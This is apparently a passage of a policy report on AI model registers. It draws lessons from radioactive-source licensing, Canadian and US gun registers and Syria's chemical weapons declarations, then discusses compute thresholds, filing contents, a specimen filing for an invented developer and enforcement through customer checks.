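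The NRC's best reply is that GAO tested category 3, the weaker tier. Sellers of category 1 and 2 material must verify the licence with a regulator, and the forged papers did not get past that check. In October 2024 the NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it judged a dirty bomb mainly by the deaths and direct health effects of radiation, and a category 3 source is unlikely to kill anyone quickly. GAO also counts evacuation and clean-up, which could cost billions of dollars, so the two agencies disagree about which harms the system should prevent. Still, calling the regulator before a sale takes little effort, and there seems to be little reason to exempt sellers of category 3 material.

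In December 2022, the NRC's staff drafted a rule to require this, but in late 2024 the agency was still defending its existing requirements (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024). Its newest proposal, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to the Physical Protection* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026), covers categories 1 and 2 and would loosen the rules for this more dangerous material. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, companies would no longer have to confirm every week that their category 2 material is still there, and security refresher training would take place every three years instead of annually. The final rule is due on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

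Licensing a buyer also does not stop its employees from stealing radioactive material. In April 2019, a technician in Arizona stole three radioactive devices from his workplace. A court filing said he meant to release the material at a nearby mall, but police arrested him first.

### Guns in Canada and the United States

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 required gun owners to have a licence, which involved a background check, and to register every gun. Handguns had required registration since 1934, so the main change to registration was to add millions of rifles and shotguns, known as long guns. The government originally told parliament that the program would cost taxpayers about C$2 million, because fees would pay for the rest. In 2002 the auditor general expected the cost to exceed C$1 billion by 2005, although this included licensing as well as the register.

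Canada's Parliament abolished the long-gun register in 2012, and the government destroyed the records. Owners still needed a licence, as the Mackenzie Institute notes, so abolition was close to a test of what the register added to licensing. There is no good evidence that killings with long guns rose as a result.

Studies of the earlier laws don't find a clear benefit either. In *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada*, Langmann (2020) compared trends in gun deaths with trends in other violent deaths from 1981 to 2016, around new laws in 1991, 1994 and 2001. Langmann found no benefit associated with the laws in overall suicide or homicide rates. Langmann had reached a similar conclusion about homicide in 2012, when Global News described the researcher as a vocal opponent of gun control. That description is a reason to read the work carefully, but not to dismiss it.

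*Murders committed with long guns have declined precipitously*, in Maclean's, reports that the rate of homicides with rifles and shotguns fell by 86% between 1975 and 2006, while the handgun rate barely changed. It argues that gun rules must therefore affect more than peaceful citizens, because the law reached rifles and shotguns, while most handguns used in murders came from the black market. This is decent evidence for gun regulation in general, but the long-gun register can explain little of the fall because most of the period came before it. Handguns had to be registered throughout the period, and criminals still got unregistered ones.

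A better defence of the register is that it helped police after a crime. In 2005 a gunman killed four officers near Mayerthorpe, Alberta. One of the rifles he carried was registered to someone else, which helped investigators find two men who had assisted him. National homicide rates would not reflect this benefit. They would also be unlikely to reveal a small effect on long-gun killings, since Canada has only a few dozen a year. Quebec valued a register enough to start its own in 2018. Registration there is free, and owners who don't comply face fines of C$500 to C$15,000, The Walrus reported.

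The US register of machine guns looks much more successful. Since 1934 owners have had to register their machine guns with the federal government, and each sale to a private buyer requires federal approval, a $200 tax, and the buyer's fingerprints and photograph. Possessing an unregistered machine gun can lead to up to ten years in prison. In 1986 Congress closed the register to new machine guns for private owners. About 175,000 older ones remain available to them, often for tens of thousands of dollars each. Only a handful of known killings have involved a lawfully registered machine gun.

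The list is just one part of this system, and probably not the most important. Approval of each sale keeps out buyers who would fail a background check, and the fixed supply has made the guns too expensive for most criminals. The law may not explain the whole result, because machine guns were uncommon in private hands before 1986 and most criminals want a weapon they can hide.

More recently, people have got around the limit on supply with a small device that turns an ordinary pistol into a machine gun. Anyone with a 3D printer and the right file can make one at home. Federal agents recovered 814 of these devices from 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 from 2017 to 2021. Possessing an unregistered device carries the same penalty as possessing an unregistered machine gun, but the devices are cheap, hard to trace and easy to copy, which makes them more like model weights than the older guns are.

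### Chemical weapons in Syria

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, each member state must declare its chemical weapons and the places where it makes or stores them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to verify the declaration and watch the weapons being destroyed. By July 2023 member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

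Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed and destroyed them. But the declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the Syrian government responsible.

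The inspectors had suspected for years that weapons were missing from Syria's declaration. They compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and listed 26 unresolved issues. Nineteen were still open in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). A UN official told the Security Council that Syria had declared 26 sites, but that the OPCW had information about more than 100 others, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

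Access changed after Assad fell in December 2024, when the new authorities let inspectors visit sites and speak to staff. In May 2026 a team searched several undeclared locations and found dozens of bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The head of the OPCW said the find confirmed that the old government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). This was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Syria's state news agency announced the destruction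 of a first missile in November, in a report by Shatta (2026).

The declaration was still useful. Destroying 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war probably prevented many deaths, although the destruction owed much to the threat of air strikes. Even the false parts helped, because they committed the government to a detailed account that inspectors could test. For more than a decade the inspectors could see that something was wrong, but they could not search the country without the government's cooperation. The convention lets one member state demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no state has ever done so.

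### How AI compares

Registers worked best when they met most of the conditions in the table below, though none met all of them and this judgement is based on only a few cases. The entries for training runs assume a high threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP.

| Condition | AI chips | Training runs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes: a few companies design and make nearly all advanced chips | Yes, for now: few developers can afford the largest runs | Only before release: afterwards anyone with a copy can supply others |
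| Hard to make and copy | Yes: a leading chip factory costs billions and takes years to build | Partly: large runs are expensive, but a given capability needs less compute each year | No: training is expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing |
| Physical inspection | Yes: officials can visit a data centre and count the chips | Partly: they can find the building, but need records to know what it computed | No: a copy fits on a few drives and could be anywhere |
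| Check at each transfer | Partly: sellers can check buyers, but resales are harder to follow | Partly: a cloud company can check a customer before renting out chips | No, once public: people can pass on copies without any seller |
| Credible penalty | Partly: manufacturers have much to lose, smugglers abroad less | Partly: a fine can reach a known developer, but perhaps not a foreign one | Partly: a state can punish the developer, but not every anonymous user |

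## How large must a training run be before it has to be registered?

Most lawmakers who regulate general-purpose AI have set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Both figures date from 2023, when they were close to the size of the largest known training runs. Either threshold is a reasonable way to identify the few companies at the frontier, but the level of danger it corresponds to changes over time because developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less compute.

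### Estimating a run from the model's design

A developer can calculate training compute from the number of chips and the time they run. It can also estimate the figure from the model's design, before it has rented a single chip. The standard formula is:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the weight should change takes about four more.

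A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, comes out just below the lower threshold:

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, a run reaches the higher one:

C = 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these, N should be the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process any one token. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

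Estimates based on chips and estimates based on parameters differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, according to a study of compute thresholds for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). This difference matters for a run close to the threshold, but not for most others, since the thresholds in use are at least ten times apart.

### What lawmakers wanted each threshold to cover

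Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which no known model had reached, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in its dataset to pass the threshold, in February 2025.

The EU wanted its threshold to cover the existing generation of models. Under its AI Act, unless there is reason to think otherwise, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, already exceeded this threshold.

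The EU also uses a much lower threshold to decide which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with one billion parameters would reach that figure after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Passing this threshold brings lighter duties than passing the higher one, and is not meant as a sign that a model is dangerous.

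The US order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, because a specialised model trained with a thousandth of the compute of a frontier language model might help someone design a pathogen.

| Threshold | Intended to cover | Known models above it in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (US, 2023) | The next generation of frontier models | 2 |
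| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Models as capable as the best of 2023 | 33, and perhaps some of 22 uncertain cases |
| 10^23 FLOP (EU) | General-purpose models of any strength | At least 324 |

The two upper counts come from a list by Epoch AI, which leaves out models that companies never announced and counts all versions built on one large run as a single model. Many of its entries are guesses based on benchmark scores, and the guesses are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the two models above 10^26, Claude Opus 4, has only a "speculative" estimate.

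The numbers have probably grown a lot since. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A small office could read 30 entries carefully, but several hundred would require a much larger staff or a much shorter form.

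Proposals for international treaties differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which include thresholds. Their thresholds range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP for licensing or monitoring, and from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP for a ban. Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, and measuring compute can't resolve that.

### The dispute over compute as a measure

Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter because developers can easily estimate it before training begins. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, and add that any threshold needs a procedure for updating it. Compute is also fairly hard to game because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a company that trains with less to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker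 model.

A crude threshold does less harm in a register than in a licensing system, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to fill in a form. The serious mistake is to miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and most of the criticism is about this.

The best-known critic is the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who called compute thresholds shortsighted in 2024. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is not stable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Risk also depends heavily on how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked how little a compute threshold has to do as a first filter.

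Evidence since then has mostly supported Hooker's view. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could treat all training after the main run as minor, because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. DeepSeek then used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this stage, according to Erben and colleagues, and got a large improvement in reasoning. Even with that included, R1 took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so one of the most discussed models of 2025 was below both main thresholds.

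According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on refining a smaller model. A register that ranked models by training compute would have put the newer model lower. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this drop in compute, so GPT-5 may be an exception.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if larger pre-training runs stop producing much improvement, more companies may reach the frontier by other routes, and regulators will no longer know whom to watch. This was partly right, since capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But the cost of building a leading model still keeps the number of companies at the frontier small.

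Developers can also improve answers after training by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at each question. No threshold in the EU or US counts this inference-time compute. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each answer. The user has to pay for the extra work every time, so this is more useful to a government or a large criminal group than to an amateur. Still, a register entry based on training alone could understate what a well-funded user can get out of a model.

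Distillation is a bigger problem for a register. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets much of the benefit of a huge training run that someone else paid for. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. Synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another model, can have a similar effect. In one experiment described by Erben and colleagues, it raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Small models trained this way tend to be good at a narrow range of tasks and weak elsewhere, but an attacker may want help with only one dangerous task.

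So training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. I still expect a register to start from it. Even Ansari, who also wants rules for inference, accepts compute thresholds as a first screen.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a constant factor r each year. Then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ r^t

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year (r = 3), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 4 × 10^23 in five. A threefold yearly fall was the usual assumption until recently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year.

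Newer estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026 Epoch AI's best guess was tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
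| 10-fold | 10^24 | 10^21 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^17 | 7 months |

Other estimates are scattered across this range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold, but had too little data for these to be reliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked only at models that reached some level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. That is close to what a regulator needs to know, which is how soon a follower can match today's frontier with less compute.

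The five-year figures deserve little trust. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, a single A100 chip could reproduce a 10^26 FLOP model in about five weeks by the end of 2031, which seems implausible. Epoch AI makes a similar point about past progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly gains would imply a millionfold improvement in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs.

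Part of the explanation may be that some improvements work best in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, a new network design and a better balance between model size and data. In its experiments, the new design was 6 times as efficient as the old one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, developers with little compute gain less than the headline rates suggest, and a threshold becomes outdated more slowly. But the experiments used far less compute than a frontier run, and they left out better data and distillation, which help small developers a great deal.

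Even threefold progress is fast compared with legislation. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a threshold meant to stop dangerous models, and that the approach would fail if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train such a model.

Many experts want a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This would exclude older models that probably do not pose serious risks. Another reason for a higher threshold is that society may adapt to once-alarming abilities, for example by using AI to repair the software flaws that AI can find.

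The two sides want the register for different purposes. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the purpose is early warning of new abilities, but fall as training becomes more efficient if the purpose is to know about every model with a particular dangerous ability. Reducing misuse requires some knowledge of the second kind, but a compute threshold can't provide it for long. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take 10^23 by now, and Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models above that level in May 2025.

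### Which computation counts

Regulators also need a rule for which computation counts toward the threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, because developers fine-tune a model many times and would have to keep recalculating the total. In the EU, a recital to the AI Act (a passage that explains how to read the law) also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

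A year later, Heim and other experts also proposed a broader rule, in the study by Erben and colleagues. The rule would count any computation that changes the final model's weights, and any that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second part is necessary. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting the learning step alone would miss more than 99% of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models raises the same issue, because the model has to generate many attempts to learn from.

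Their rule leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. This avoids counting the same computation toward several models, but it also lets a company buy a large set of answers from a stronger model without adding anything to its own total. Developers could also skip detailed accounts of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless officials ask for them. That would reduce paperwork, but R1's reasoning training used about 20% of its training compute, so the exemption could cover the step that made a model much more capable.

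### When a modified model counts as new

Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The rule applies only to outside companies. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original developer always counts as part of the same model, so a single register entry could cover a model that changes greatly over several years.

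A third of the original training compute is a high threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it before the result counted as a new model. Erben and colleagues estimate that one main stage of Meta's own fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Another company could use 36 times that much without reaching the threshold.

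California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuned models. Pistillo and colleagues report that a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

Both rules would miss the modification that matters most for misuse, training away a model's safeguards, because it takes very little compute. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would also cover thousands of harmless adaptations by students and small firms, and people who remove safeguards to do harm would not register anyway. It makes more sense for the original developer to state in its registry entry whether outsiders can get the weights and how easily the safeguards can be removed.

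### Small biology models

Specialised biology models fall below any threshold designed for chatbots. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's 2025 DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the biology threshold in Biden's order but less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

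A separate threshold is therefore sensible, but it has drawbacks. At 10^23 FLOP it covers universities and non-profit institutes, which a high threshold is supposed to exempt. It also depends on the definition of a biology model, since a general model trained on a great deal of biology would not qualify. And compute is a poor measure of what a model has learned. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution. A model of the same size trained on those viruses would use the same compute and could be much more dangerous, so a register of biology models should include information about their training data.

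### Other ways to decide who must register

Lawmakers can base the threshold on training cost instead of compute, or combine the two. The final version of Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. A cost test protects small companies, but it would exempt increasingly powerful models as compute gets cheaper. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, according to *From AGI to ASI*, so after five years $100 million would buy about 7.6 times as much training compute.

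California's 2025 frontier AI law uses a revenue test, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to check and does not depend on how developers train their models, so it fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating developers. But the test would miss a laboratory with billions in investment and nothing on sale, and might miss one funded by a government or a wealthy parent company. Revenue is a better guide to which developers can afford extra duties than to which ones have dangerous models.

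Capability tests come closest to measuring what officials want to know. Officials could require registration of any model that gives substantial help with making a pathogen, however little compute it took to train. But developers can test a model only after building it, and a small developer may not know how. Tests are therefore a good second trigger, for models that the compute threshold missed.

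A compromise called effective compute multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency since some base year. In principle, this would keep the threshold from becoming outdated as training gets more efficient. But nobody knows the multiplier well enough to put it in a law, because two estimates within Epoch AI's range could differ 25-fold after a single year.

The remaining option is a threshold that an agency can revise. The European Commission can change the EU's figure without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed it to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supports revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest their classification. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*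 (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But by April the Commission had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The select agent list was also slow to change, despite being reviewed every two years.

An automatic rule would avoid the delay. Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and reviewing it twice a year. The threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, and some models that could still do harm would fall below it, so developers should have to keep existing entries up to date even after that happens. Officials also need the power to require registration of new models below the threshold based on other evidence, such as a worrying test result.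 The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk regardless of its training compute.

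## What should developers have to file, and how could a government check it?

Developers should file a short plan just before a large training run and a fuller entry, with test results, before they release the model. A government can check the size of a declared run fairly well if the developer rents its chips from another company. It has a good chance of noticing an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP on its own territory, because such a run takes tens of thousands of chips. It is much less likely to notice a run a hundred times smaller, or one in a country that does not cooperate.

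### Four designs for a register

Hadfield and colleagues outlined a register in July 2023. The same month, *Frontier AI Regulation* set out a wider range of tools, from voluntary disclosure to licences. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues specified each item of a registration form. Hadfield restated the 2023 plan in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) and explained how officials could use it to halt a model.

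| | Hadfield and colleagues | *Frontier AI Regulation* | McKernon and colleagues | Hadfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 | Developers of frontier models | Developers whose models pass any of several thresholds | Developers who want to offer a frontier model in the country |
| When | Before release | Left open, but could start before training | Before public release, with updates twice a year | Before release |
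| What | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Documents on the model and how the company built it, and possibly accidents | About a dozen fields, including security and test results | Compute, parameters, data and its sources, tests, known risks |
| Who can see it | Government | A few officials | Approved officials, though anyone can check whether a model is registered | Government, though buyers can check a model's status |
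| Penalty | At least removal from the register | Publicity, fines or loss of market access | A share of turnover or a daily fine, and fines for buyers | Penalties for false or incomplete filings, and for buyers who fail to check |

Gillian Hadfield contributed to all four, so they are closer to one school of thought than to four independent judgements. They agree on the basic facts an official would need, but differ more on timing and on a few sensitive fields. The 2023 plan leaves the weights and the training data with the developer.

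### When to file

A developer becomes more certain of its plans as a training run approaches. According to Erben and colleagues, three months to a year before training, the developer usually knows roughly how many chips it will have. One to three months ahead, it has a draft design. In the last few weeks, it runs small experiments to predict how the full model will perform, and then it commits the chips. Training usually takes two to six months.

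One recommendation is that the developer first notify the government when it commits the chips. Estimates of when this happens range from a few days to four weeks before training starts. By then the developer can reliably estimate how much compute the run will use, but it has not yet spent most of the money. A second filing would follow when training ends, and a third when the model is final.

McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model just before its public release, because earlier entries would be less accurate and companies try out many models that they never release. They accept that a model can do harm before then, and they want governments to look at earlier stages eventually. But they think this would take a larger agency and more cooperation from developers than a new register would be sure to have.

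The case for filing twice seems stronger, because the first filing can be very short. A few weeks' notice before training is too little for officials to influence the design of the run, but the months of training give them time to find testers, arrange secure access and ask about the release. If they first hear of the model just before release, they have to do all this while the company waits to launch.

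Some developers may stop training in separate runs and instead keep updating one model indefinitely, which would leave no start date to report. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a company should notify the government when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### The disputed fields

One dispute is over whether developers should have to say where their training data came from. Hadfield wants them to describe the nature and sources of their data. McKernon and colleagues would ask only for the amount of data and its types, chosen from a list. They expect companies to resist naming their sources, partly because doing so could expose them to copyright claims, and they don't want that fight to delay the register.

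The shorter version covers most of what matters for preventing misuse. The suggested list includes genetic data and data on the toxicity of chemicals, and officials would have reason to look more closely at a developer who ticks either box. The list would not show whether the developer had left out the most dangerous material, as the developers of Evo 2 did, but officials could ask about that.

It is harder to decide which hardware details to require, because information that helps an official check a filing could also help a thief or a saboteur. McKernon and colleagues would leave out the location of the chips but ask for the total speed of the cluster, the name of any cloud company and, less firmly, the number and type of chips. Erben and colleagues want the number, type and running time of the chips, because officials cannot recalculate the compute without them. They also think developers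 regard these details as less sensitive than the model's design. A reasonable compromise is to require the number and type of chips on the form and let officials get the address from the cloud company if they need it.

None of the three proposals for a register requires any particular safety test. McKernon and colleagues would have developers report the tests they have already run, including successful attempts to get around the safeguards. That keeps costs down, but a company that tests less will have fewer bad results to report. The form should therefore list the main dangers, such as help with pathogens or cyberattacks, and developers should have to write "not tested" beside any they have not tested for.

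Erben and colleagues mention another way to make the first filing more useful. A developer could predict, before training, how the model will score on certain tests. If the finished model scores far better than predicted, the developer understands what it is building less well than it thought, and officials have a reason to ask for more precautions.

Openness may be the most important item in the filing for dealing with misuse. McKernon and colleagues want developers to report whether outsiders can get the weights, the training data or the source code, and under what licence. Developers could group similar models into a family with a single main entry, but every model in the family would need the same openness and security, so a company could not register an open-weight model under the entry for a hosted one.

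### A specimen filing

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield AI, plans to train a model called Heron-2. It rents 36,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at about 989 trillion operations per second. It expects 40% utilisation, meaning the chips will do useful work at 40% of their rated speed. Seven weeks into training, the company changes its plans.

| Field | First filing, 8 February 2027 | Update, 20 April 2027 |
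|---|---|---|
| Contact | Head of safety, with a number that someone answers at any hour | No change |
| Chips | 36,000 H100s from one named cloud company | No change |
| Training dates | 1 March to 29 May (90 days) | 1 March to 20 June (112 days) |
| Utilisation | 40% expected | 40% measured so far |
| Active parameters | 600 billion | No change |
| Training data | 30 trillion tokens of text, code and images | 37.5 trillion tokens, now including genetic sequences |
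| Compute, from the chips | 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.38 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Compute, from the design | 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Security of the weights | Encrypted storage; 40 named staff have access | No change |
| Planned tests | Help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons | Adds help with pathogens, by outside testers |
| Planned release | Hosted access in September | Hosted access in September; weights published in November |

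Larkfield works out the first pair of compute figures like this:

from the chips: 36,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP

from the design: 6 × (6 × 10^11 parameters) × (3 × 10^13 tokens) = 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP

In August, Larkfield would file a third time, replacing its plans with the test results and the final compute, including any refinement after the main run. It would also describe how it will monitor users. McKernon and colleagues would ask, too, what kind of incident would make the company respond and when it would tell the government.

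The most important changes in April are that the model will now train on genetic sequences and that anyone will be able to download it in November. The run has also grown by a quarter, which makes a modest difference to what the model can do. An official who tracked only the FLOP figure would see the growth in compute but miss the other two changes.

Under the rules that McKernon and colleagues propose, a new version of a model needs a full entry if it exceeds its family's best by about 20% in size, compute, data or score on a test of dangerous abilities. Otherwise, the regular twice-yearly update is enough. An open-weight version would need its own entry because its openness differs, but the developer could file it the day before publishing. Developers should therefore have to file an update within days of changing the type of data, the security of the weights or the plan for release.

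### What filing would cost

This paperwork costs a frontier developer very little compared with the training run itself. Larkfield's first plan uses about 78 million chip-hours, which would cost $78 million even at $1 per chip-hour. If the filings took 500 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, they would add $100,000, or about 0.13%.

The same form would be a serious burden for smaller runs. A run of 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for biology models in Biden's order, needs about 70,000 chip-hours, or $70,000 at the same price. Filling in the form would cost more than the computing. A register that includes small biology models needs a much shorter form for them, perhaps with only a contact, the type of data, the tests and the release plan.

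A related objection, from *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that a fixed threshold will eventually reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This is a good reason to revise the threshold and keep the form short, but a weaker reason to have no register, since a firm that can pay for a run of this size can also pay for the work of describing it. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that governments subsidise smaller developers for heavier duties, such as security measures.

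### Making customers check

Governments could fine developers who don't file, but fines are hard to set and enforce. McKernon and colleagues note that a fixed amount could ruin a university team and be trivial for a large company. They propose a percentage of turnover or a fixed daily fine, depending on how serious and frequent the violations are. A percentage fine has the same weakness as a revenue threshold, since a laboratory without sales would pay almost nothing. Officials also have to find the violations, which depends on how many investigators they have.

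All three register proposals therefore put a duty on customers as well. Hadfield compares this to the rules for employers, who face penalties if they hire someone without checking that the person is allowed to work in the country. A business that buys access to a frontier model would similarly have to check that the model is registered, as would a company that builds the model into a phone or a search engine and sells it on.

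After filing, the developer would receive a unique number and a digital certificate. The customer's software would look up the number, either once at purchase or each time it sends a request to the model. If officials suspended the registration, the lookup would fail and the customer would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" because it could quickly halt commercial use if, for example, one developer discovered a dangerous ability that its competitors had not tested for.

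McKernon and colleagues prefer this to fines because it spreads the work of enforcement across the market. A developer that fails to register loses its business customers, even if no investigator looks at it. The rule also covers foreign developers, who must register to sell in the country even if they have no office or chips there.

McKernon and colleagues suggest that registered developers could display a stamp or logo, though they warn that it would have to be hard to forge. In the US, undercover auditors used forged licences to buy radioactive material, because sellers did not have to check the regulator's records. An automatic lookup in the register itself is safer, and it would cost a software company very little.

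If a model is missing from the register, a customer has no easy way to tell whether it is too small to need registration or the developer is breaking the law. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to demand a guarantee in the contract, which would work between companies with lawyers. It would help other customers if developers of borderline models had to publish a signed statement that their models are below the threshold, with a penalty if it is false.

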